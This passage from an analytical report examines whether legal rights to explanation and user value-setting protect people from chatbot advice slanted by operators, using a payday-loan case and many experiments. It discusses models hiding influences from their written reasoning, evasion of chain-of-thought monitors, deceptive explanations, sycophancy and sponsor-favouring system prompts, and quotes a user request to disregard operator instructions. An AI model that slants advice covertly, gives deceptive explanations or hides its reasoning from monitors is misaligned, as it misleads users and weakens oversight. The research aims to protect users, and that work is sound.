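Extending the SCHUFA ruling to bring advice under Article 22 would rely on a weak analogy. The argument would be that if a score is a decision because banks nearly always follow it, advice might be a decision if users nearly always follow it. But the bank's reliance on the score determined what happened to someone else, whereas a user who relies on advice is choosing for herself. Users also don't follow advice reliably. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, many people passed over the sponsored titles even when the chatbot openly promoted them.

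The argument is stronger if the advisor removes options. Suppose the budgeting app calculates from the woman's data that she is unlikely to qualify for a cheap loan from a credit union, so it leaves that loan off her list. She can't choose a loan she never sees, so the calculation has much the same effect as a bank's refusal.

She could also argue that the relevant decision was the operator's choice to target her. European data-protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2018, and the CJEU cited them on other points in the Dun & Bradstreet case. According to the guidelines, targeted advertising usually has no significant effect on people but can have one if it exploits their vulnerabilities. One example in the guidelines is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, accepts one and falls further into debt.

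On this view, the operator's software made a decision about the woman when it identified her as someone with money trouble and brought up payday lenders for that reason. The operator would then need her explicit consent or another exception, and would have to explain the procedure it actually applied, which should include its instruction about lenders. This argument is the most promising way to get a faithful explanation of advice, but the guidelines are not binding and neither CJEU judgment tested it. The argument would also fail against a chatbot that recommended payday loans to everyone, because that chatbot would not be using anyone's data to single them out.

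Asking for the data is a more certain route. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to know why the organisation uses it and who receives it, even without an automated decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU confirmed that this right covers a profile the company created itself. The woman might learn that the operator had labelled her "in arrears" and sent her details to two lenders. She probably wouldn't see the system prompt, because it usually contains no information about her. The operator has a month to reply, and up to two more if the request is complex, so the loan could fall due before she gets an answer.

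The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria by which their software selects or ranks what users see, and why those criteria matter as much as they do. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A budgeting chatbot that writes private replies probably isn't one. Some large chatbots may be covered, since the preamble to the AI Omnibus accepts that an AI system can qualify as a very large platform or search engine, or be part of one. Even then, the duty is to describe how the system ranks things in general, so a user would learn that commercial terms affect the ranking, but not whether they put a particular loan first.

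The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for an explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Lenders and credit intermediaries must tell people when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer. The budgeting app may not have this duty, because the directive does not treat a business that only introduces borrowers to lenders as an intermediary.

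### The United States

American law also distinguishes between decisions and advice. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the specific main reasons. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But there is no general federal right to the reasons behind a recommendation.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, so it can apply when a human makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.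 Businesses will have to explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists recommendations among the outputs that the law covers. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* describes the people it protects, apart from employees and job applicants, as those whose access, eligibility or opportunity is "evaluated in a consequential decision". That description fits a loan applicant when a tool recommends that the lender reject her, but generally not a borrower when a chatbot recommends a lender to her, unless the chatbot also screens her for eligibility.

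The privacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Colorado's AI law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can bring a case. Someone who is refused a loan and never receives the required explanation will not be able to sue for it under this law.

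## Do explanations help people resist slanted advice?

A right to an explanation protects people against undue influence only if explanations help them tell good advice from bad. Most experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice, whatever its quality. The results vary partly because researchers use "explanation" to mean reasons for following the advice, evidence the user can check, or an account of what actually produced the advice.

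| What she gets | Example | Could it reveal the operator's motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice | The loan would bring both cards up to date by tomorrow | No |
| Evidence she can check | The lender's price list | No, but it could show her that the loan is a bad deal |
| An account of what produced the advice | The operator told the chatbot to mention lenders to people with money trouble | Yes, if the account is complete |

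A chatbot may be unable to explain what produced its advice. When a user asks why it recommended a loan, it writes new text that may not describe what influenced the earlier reply. The chatbot may have no information about a slant that came from training, and if the slant came from the system prompt, the operator may have told the chatbot to keep the prompt confidential.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it matches how the model reached its answer) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they are trying to do). An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful. Sun warns that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's faults.

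### Do explanations improve people's judgment of advice?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Half of the participants saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a short explanation of it.

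Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice (40.0% without an explanation, 37.7% with one). The true rejection rate with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Mishra and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

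People who saw explanations still made better decisions overall, by about 3 percentage points, because the advice was usually right. Someone who accepted all of it would have judged 75% of the cars correctly, while participants judged 62% to 67% correctly, depending on what they saw. If an advisor were wrong most of the time, explanations that led people to accept more of its advice, right or wrong, would do harm. The AI's errors were also not deliberate, and nobody had written the explanations to sell an overpriced car.

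The experiment also tested a more detailed kind of openness by showing some participants the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the car's specifications, along with its overall advice. This raised acceptance of correct advice by about 5 percentage points but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. The same mistake could lead people to trust a chatbot that gives several reasons for a payday loan, even though a single instruction from the operator can produce all of them.

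### Evidence that people can check

Evidence may be more useful than reasons because it lets people test the advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites with the help of an AI system that was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants saw the system's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

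| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but people with explanations opened fewer documents. This did little harm here, perhaps because almost everyone opened some of the evidence and because the explanations sometimes revealed errors. One participant reported spotting mistakes in the AI's logic by reading them. Checking less could matter more with a slanted advisor, whose explanation might satisfy people who would otherwise have looked at the documents.

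Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. However, every group had access to it, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without it. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the documents opened in the same window as the claim and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people had to follow links to outside pages, and only 10% to 28% did so. Participants also tried to guess how trustworthy the unnamed sources were, and some took the presence of statistics as a good sign, which a dishonest source could easily exploit.

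The effort of checking may explain why experiments on explanations have had conflicting results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort and benefits of checking the AI's answer against those of simply trusting it. It supports this with five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers, and explanations reduced these errors in some conditions. A route drawn through a maze is evidence as well as an explanation, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, while a paragraph on why a used car is worth its price is much harder to check.

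Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on company chatbots and similar tools in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They report that citing sources tends to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, but descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising.

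The woman with the credit cards could check some things easily. A common price for an American payday loan is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, or about 390% a year. If the chatbot showed her that figure beside the interest rate on her cards, she might reject the loan without learning about the operator's fee. But evidence helps her check only what the chatbot mentions. She would not learn from a price list that her card companies might accept a reduced payment plan, and leaving out that plan was the most damaging part of the advice.

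### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can also make false claims more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The labels were wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

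*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because they had more room to do so. If someone already thinks a headline is probably true, an honest explanation can move the rating only slightly, while a deceptive one can move it most of the way down the scale. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the finding that deceptive explanations add to the effect of a wrong verdict.

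People who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong first answers were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not support the verdict. This suggests that people can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. But the reasons given for a payday loan do support taking one, and the problem is what they leave out.

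GPT-3 is now far out of date, but a recent experiment suggests the same. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had more than 200 people rate their trust in AI answers on a seven-point scale. Some answers were right and came with ordinary explanations, while others were wrong and came with explanations meant to mislead. In about 65% of cases, participants said their trust depended on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference.

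People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on what they already knew, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. This is a problem because people often ask for advice on questions they find hard and don't know much about. The experiment measured stated trust, though, and people may be more careful when they have to act on an answer.

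### Reasons in moral advice

Reasons might matter most in moral advice, because people can weigh a moral argument without checking any facts. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested the effect of reasons in May 2023, using the trolley problem in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five people. They reused two of ChatGPT's answers from their earlier experiment, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Participants read either a whole answer or only the sentence with the recommendation, and were told that the advice came from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The researchers analysed the 1,269 people who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

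| Advice and named source | Thought pushing was right, after advice with an argument | Thought pushing was right, after advice without one |
|---|---|---|
| For pushing, from ChatGPT | 70% | 77% |
| For pushing, from a moral advisor | 75% | 78% |
| Against pushing, from ChatGPT | 27% | 23% |
| Against pushing, from a moral advisor | 18% | 19% |

The advice greatly affected people's judgments, but the arguments had no significant effect. People did notice the arguments, since those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it didn't. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, suggests that people may accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, making a chatbot give its reasons would not protect people much, because they would have followed the advice anyway.

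The trolley problem is an odd test of everyday advice, since few people have strong reasons ready for either choice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to keep an agreement to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a website where it might fetch $300. In the third study, 663 British adults judged a dilemma before and after reading advice that always favoured the selfish option. The researchers had prepared this advice beforehand but presented it as coming from a working chatbot, which participants chatted with only about other questions. One group got sensible reasons, another got no reasons, only a restatement of the situation at similar length, and a third got absurd reasons, for instance that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

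Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. In both groups, people's judgments became more selfish by an average of about 8 points on the study's scale. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, although the researchers had not predicted this. As in the trolley experiment, people thought the advice with sensible reasons was better supported, and they were more likely to say it had made them rethink their answer.

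Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice as long as it "seems good enough". In their other studies, people trusted a human philosopher more than an AI but found both equally persuasive, and a chatbot that had just given poor advice persuaded them as much as one that had given good advice. On this account, people accept advice unless they notice an obvious fault in it. Slanted advice would usually pass this check, because an operator has no reason to defend its sponsors with obviously faulty advice.

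People may instead have worked out the case for the selfish option themselves after the recommendation drew their attention to it. Even the version without reasons told them that the website might pay $100 more, which is the main argument for that option. The researchers consider relying on one's own evaluation of reasons much less worrying than deference, but the experiment can't fully separate the two.

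These results also seem to conflict with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI persuaded people more when it made more checkable claims. The most likely explanation is that the questions differ. Someone with a view on a government policy may not know many of the relevant facts, so a chatbot can supply new ones, whereas participants in the laptop dilemma already have all the facts. If so, giving reasons will increase a slanted advisor's influence most on subjects where the user has the most to learn, such as debt or medicine.

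### Explanations for sale

An explanation can be accurate and still serve an advertiser. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes an "explanation platform" that would sell advertising space beside explanations of automated decisions. For example, a recruiter's software might tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have won them an interview, and an online Python programming course could pay to appear next to that explanation. Debt-consolidation firms or bankruptcy lawyers might advertise beside the explanation for a refused loan. The platform would share the income with the recruiter or bank, much as Google shares advertising income with websites.

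The paper makes a serious case for the idea. Companies rarely offer explanations to consumers, partly because explanations cost money and can expose faults in a system. Advertising would give companies a reason to offer more explanations, and the ads would help some applicants find the course or service they needed.

Explanations can themselves be slanted, because a single decision usually has many correct ones. A bank that rejected a loan applicant might have accepted her if she had had fewer debts, a higher income or a longer credit history. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that the bank could choose whichever explanation earned it the most from advertising. If debt-consolidation firms paid the most, the bank would cite her debts, even if waiting three months would have been enough to get the loan. *Monetizing Explainable AI* adds that a bank could earn more by refusing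 more people, since each refusal creates another explanation to sell.

This scenario doesn't describe an existing market, but it exposes a weakness in the legal right to an explanation. Each explanation the bank could choose would truthfully tell the applicant how different data would have changed the outcome, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that this may satisfy the law. Requiring the bank to list every change that would have altered the outcome, or at least the easiest, would make selective explanations harder to sell.

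### Can people see a slant in a model's reasoning?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some services show users all or part of it. This text is the closest thing most users have to an account of what produced the advice.

Visible reasoning let users catch Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. In one test, Simon Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning referred to Musk's views, and the model searched for his posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". The answer alone would not have shown that the model had consulted Musk's views. xAI later instructed Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. This may have stopped the searches, but if the model kept the same leaning without searching,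 users would find it much harder to detect.

A model's reasoning can also reveal a commercial motive. In tests by Maier and colleagues, models mentioned sponsors in their private reasoning but not in their replies. Users of a real service would benefit only if the operator showed them the reasoning, and an operator that wanted to hide its sponsors would have no incentive to do so.

Written reasoning can also leave out what drove an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, but the test closely resembles the budgeting app case, because an instruction about lenders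 is also text that can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Omissions may be less common when a model needs to reason at length to act on an influence, as Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They found that models had trouble hiding their aims when a task was too difficult to do without written reasoning. This is reassuring about complicated schemes but less so about advice, since a model can put a sponsor first in a list without elaborate reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

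A more dependable way to find out what produced an answer is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Sun describes methods that delete or replace individual words in a model's input and measure the effect. Someone with access to the budgeting app's system prompt could test the instruction about lenders this way, asking the woman's question 100 times with it and 100 times without it. If the payday loan came first in 90 replies with the instruction and in 5 without it, the instruction would be the main cause, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

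This test can miss influences that work together. If the operator had put the instruction in two places, deleting one copy might change nothing. Deleting text from the prompt also can't remove a slant that came from training.

The woman cannot edit the system prompt, but she can change her question. She could ask in a new conversation how to pay off two credit cards, without mentioning that she has fallen behind on payments. If the answer no longer included the lenders, she would know that the advisor had suggested them because she was behind. She still wouldn't know whether the operator earned a fee, because an honest advisor might also suggest different options to someone who is behind on payments.

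## Can users set the advisor's values themselves?

Users can also tell an advisor what matters to them before it answers, so that it weighs their options by their values instead of the operator's. Philosophers proposed this before chatbots could do it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, described software that would take a person's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best met those criteria.

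### Advice that starts from the user's morals

Their opening example is a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. This person has the values and lacks only the information and the time to use it. The advisor would supply the information, much as a phone app finds cheap restaurants nearby. An American group, the Humane Eating Project, had already built an app that found restaurants serving vegan dishes or humanely raised meat.

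Many people could not state their principles if asked, so the advisor would question them about particular cases, work out rules from their answers and store the rules for later. It could also rank options by how well they fitted those rules. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic but was unsure what that required could choose a version of the advisor prepared by Catholic experts.

The proposal adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the artificial advisor would tell users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects users' autonomy, because the users supply the principles.

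The advice would not rest entirely on the user's own values, though. They suggest that a panel of moral experts build in some limits, for instance against advising anyone to kill or steal. They also hope that the advisor would gradually improve users' moral views and perhaps even become a "persuader". An advisor that tries to change the values it is applying is no longer only under the user's control, and its users would have as much reason to want purpose disclosure as those of any other persuasive chatbot.

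### Whose values, and from which day?

Klenk (2019) objected, in an essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily, that the machine's designers decide which values it has and how to put them into practice. A menu of settings doesn't remove this problem. A budgeting app could offer sliders for speed, convenience and privacy but none for avoiding debt. A payday loan would still score well on all three, even though the user had chosen every setting.

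In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about limits set by experts. A built-in rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and somebody has to decide which prevails. Giubilini and Savulescu had argued that exceptions to these limits would be rare, and that liberal societies already enforce some principles on people who don't share them. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day.

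Liu and colleagues' main objection is that people don't have one stable set of values to enter. They cite psychological research showing that values shift with experience and that moral judgments depend on how a choice is presented. For example, someone's views on racial justice might have changed after they watched the video of George Floyd's murder, and they might have noticed the change only after following advice based on their old views. People also partly construct their preferences when they face a decision, so they could never enter "true" values free of bias. Liu and colleagues think people need this variability to respond to new situations, so they don't regard it as a fault.

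The objection matters for the woman with two overdue credit cards. On a calm day, she might set the app not to suggest new borrowing. A month later, with a debt collector on the phone, she might want money by tomorrow more than anything else. If the app kept to the old setting, it might save her from a bad loan, but it would overrule what she now wants. Psychology can't settle which preference should count. The app could at least show her the old setting and ask whether she still agrees with it.

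Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial reply because they expected users to revise their values. Someone who enters utilitarian principles might be told to give half her income to charity. She could decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and judgments "reflective equilibrium". It works only if users question surprising advice, but in the trolley experiments people's judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read.

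Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, propose a different design to deal with this. They distinguish deference from what they call inspiration, in which people come to see something for themselves. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you defer by taking their word for it, but if they point at the window, you can check. People who merely defer to a moral advisor gain no understanding and may lose the skill of moral judgment, much as people who always follow GPS directions get worse at finding their way. Landes and his colleagues therefore favour "Socratic" advisors, which question users instead of telling them what to do. Such an advisor might ask the woman whether she had called her card companies. But a question can be as slanted as a recommendation, for example if the advisor asks how she would feel if both cards were up to date by tomorrow.

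A small study supports the idea that people discover some of their values during use. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 academics kept diaries of moments when a chatbot's help with their research didn't fit the situation. They then worked out in workshops which values had been at stake, such as research integrity and sustainability. They had experienced most of these moments as unexpected replies or breakdowns in a task, not as breaches of an ethical principle. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and can't represent the public. Still, their experience suggests that users should be able to change an advisor's settings mid-conversation, when they notice something is wrong.

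### How value-setting works

The simplest method is for the user to write the preference down, such as "lowest total cost matters most to me", in a message or in the standing instructions that many chatbots let users save. The app then adds this text to the model's input. A slider can work the same way if the app turns its position into a phrase such as "slightly values security".

A value profile records the user's values through a questionnaire instead of in their own words. Researchers often use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes 57 people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. The answers produce scores for the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement and tradition.

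Developers can also change the model itself. In activation steering, they record the model's internal activity on texts that express a value and on texts that don't, then add the difference to that activity while the model is writing. In fine-tuning, they train the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that expresses the value. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do either, so they would depend on the provider to do it.

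### How well do models follow a person's values?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared most of these methods in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They selected 152 people with very different value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, and used a language model to write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. Such conflicts are common in practice, appearing in a quarter of the requests for personal advice in a sample of 10,000 real opening messages to chatbots.

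For each dilemma, a model rated how relevant each of the 19 values was: 0 for irrelevant, 0.5 for partly relevant and 1 for central. The researchers then combined this rating with the person's score for the value, which is positive if the person ranks the value above their own average and negative if below:

priority = person's score × relevance

The advisor received the two values with the highest priority. It also received up to two relevant values that the person cared little about, with an instruction to give them less weight.

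Suppose the woman asks whether to borrow from her brother, and she scores 0.6 on security, 0.9 on protecting her public image and 1.1 on thinking for herself. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 0, the priorities are 0.6, 0.45 and 0. The advisor would address her security and her public image, and would leave out thinking for herself, her strongest value, because it has no bearing on the question.

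| What the researchers gave or did to the model | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Relevant values only | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Relevant values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Relevant values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.4 |

The match is a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the answers expressed the relevant values in the person's own order of priority and 0 would mean no relationship. Demographic facts hardly helped. The model did better with a few values relevant to the question than with the whole profile. These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, but the prompting methods ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

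A language model had scored the answers in the table, and people found the improvement much harder to see. When 51 people rated a sample, they gave the targeted values 4.62 out of 6 in answers written with the relevant values and 4.44 in ordinary answers. This test left out the two methods that change the model, which might have produced a more visible difference. Neither measure shows whether the recommendation changed, since a chatbot could mention the woman's security in every paragraph and still rank the payday loan first.

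The relevance ratings are another weak point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh applied the same ratings to everyone, and they acknowledge that people may see different values in the same situation. An operator with a sponsor could also abuse the ratings by leaving the user's settings untouched and rating inconvenient values as irrelevant.

Accuracy also depended on what people valued. It was highest for those who put care for others or tolerance first, and lowest for those who put power, status, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that self-interested priorities are harder to instil because developers train models to be cautious and considerate by default.

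In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found related resistance in larger models. They tested ten models on 500 questions, telling them to answer as someone who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected one of 32 values, duties and rights. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely moved away from benevolence even when told to reject it strongly, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way. Conformity hardly shifted in either direction. The same slider could therefore have a large effect in one advisor and almost none in another.

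Settings also interfered with each other. Kim and colleagues set five values at once: one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated the answers. When it was universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, a strong instruction to reject benevolence only brought it close to neutral. Conformity could fall even though the instructions slightly favoured it. If users had five sliders and turned one up to its maximum, the positions of the other four might therefore give a false picture of the advisor's values.

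Some of this resistance resembles the moral limits that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted, and few people need an advisor that rejects benevolence. But someone deciding whether to accept a demanding promotion may reasonably put achievement first. An advisor that then keeps bringing up family time is applying its designers' priorities, as Klenk feared.

### Asking for a table

Users may be able to resist a sponsor's influence without a value profile. Maier and colleagues tested four short additions to the user's message in the flight-booking task, where the system prompt encouraged models to favour sponsoring airlines.

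| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

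Asking for a table worked better than changing the operator's instructions. When the researchers rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to put the customer's interests first, its sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, but when the user asked for a table, they fell to zero. The model most resistant to this request was Granite 4.0 Micro, a small model from IBM, which still recommended the sponsor in 8 of 100 trials. When the user added nothing to the prompt, the measured rate for the open-weight models ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the AI judge. The choice of judge made little difference when the user did add a request.

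The table may not fully explain the result. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open-weight models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. In effect, the user had made low cost the deciding value. Asking the model to change roles was much less reliable. Gemma 4 E4B recommended sponsors in 46% of trials after that request, compared with 45% before. An exact decision rule seems to protect users better than a general request to take their side.

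This is encouraging for user calibration, but flights are an easy case because price is a single number and the model had information on both flights. A traveller who cared most about comfort or emissions would need a different rule and might not have the figures to apply it.

Payday loans, which the same models promoted in almost every trial, are a harder case. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people, even in school, to ask for comparison tables, but they don't expect this to help someone in financial distress. That expectation rests on argument, because they didn't test any of the four requests on payday loans.

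A table might help the woman if it listed the interest rates and included a reduced payment plan. In the flight test, the prompt supplied the options, but a budgeting chatbot would have to come up with them itself. It could produce a table comparing only three payday lenders, which would look just as neutral.

### Operators' instructions and defaults

A user's request worked even though developers train models to give system prompts priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the provider's basic rules come first, the operator's instructions second, and users' saved preferences last.

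This is probably because the flight site's instruction was mild. A model could favour sponsors in general and still give the cheapest flight to a user who asked for it. An order never to recommend other airlines would rule that out, and the table request might then fail. This explanation is supported by the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Maier and colleagues describe as a strong instruction-follower. When the user told it to disregard the operator's instructions, it still recommended sponsors in 13% of trials, more than any other model. It never did so with the table request, which didn't challenge the operator directly.

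A user's settings may also lose their effect during a long conversation. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research in which models drifted away from an assigned persona within about eight turns. Newer models may follow their instructions for longer.

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that 79% wanted some influence over system prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More wanted to set preferences (20%), choose from ready-made options (15%) or have the prompt adapt to them automatically (14%). One participant wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". Asked when they wanted this influence, 47% chose a settings page they could open at any time and 38% chose their first use of the system. The participants used AI often, 44% of them at least daily, so the survey may overstate how much the wider public cares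 about having this influence.

Users may also want a setting but never change it. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many of these employees kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Users may be just as likely to keep an advisor's default values, particularly if they have to answer 57 questions to change them.

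Even an excellent tool has little overall effect if few users ask for it. If one user in ten asked the open-weight models for a table, the average rate of sponsored recommendations would fall only from 46.9% to 42.3%. An operator could protect everyone by making the table the default, but one that earns money from sponsors has little reason to do so.

### Will a tuned advisor only confirm what users think?

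Users who control an advisor may choose one that agrees with them. Ghosh and colleagues review research in which agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views and actions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred these chatbots and trusted them more. The chatbots also left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Automatic adaptation could make this worse, because a system that learned from users' ratings would probably learn to agree with them.

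However, setting an advisor's values differs from asking it to agree with you. An advisor that puts honesty first may tell users to confess something they would rather hide, whereas one told to take their side will not. Giubilini and Savulescu's charity example shows that a person's own principles can lead to unwelcome advice. The distinction is less clear for some values, because a user who ranks loyalty to family above everything will seldom hear the advisor make the case for breaking off contact with an abusive parent.

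Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing answers from several personas side by side, so that users have to compare them. The woman might see replies from a cautious saver, a debt counsellor and someone who has used payday loans. This could expose her to the payment plan even if her settings favoured speed. Ghosh and colleagues say that researchers have mostly tested such ideas with automated scores or expert ratings, not with real users. The operator would write the personas and could give all of them the same sponsor.

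Value settings create a further danger, because the operator can learn from them what persuades the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to people's values is likely to be more persuasive, and that someone who wanted to influence them could use the same profile. If the woman tells the app that her children's security comes first, that setting should move the loan down her list. A chatbot instructed to promote lenders could instead use it to sell her the loan, by saying that borrowing would keep the children's home safe.

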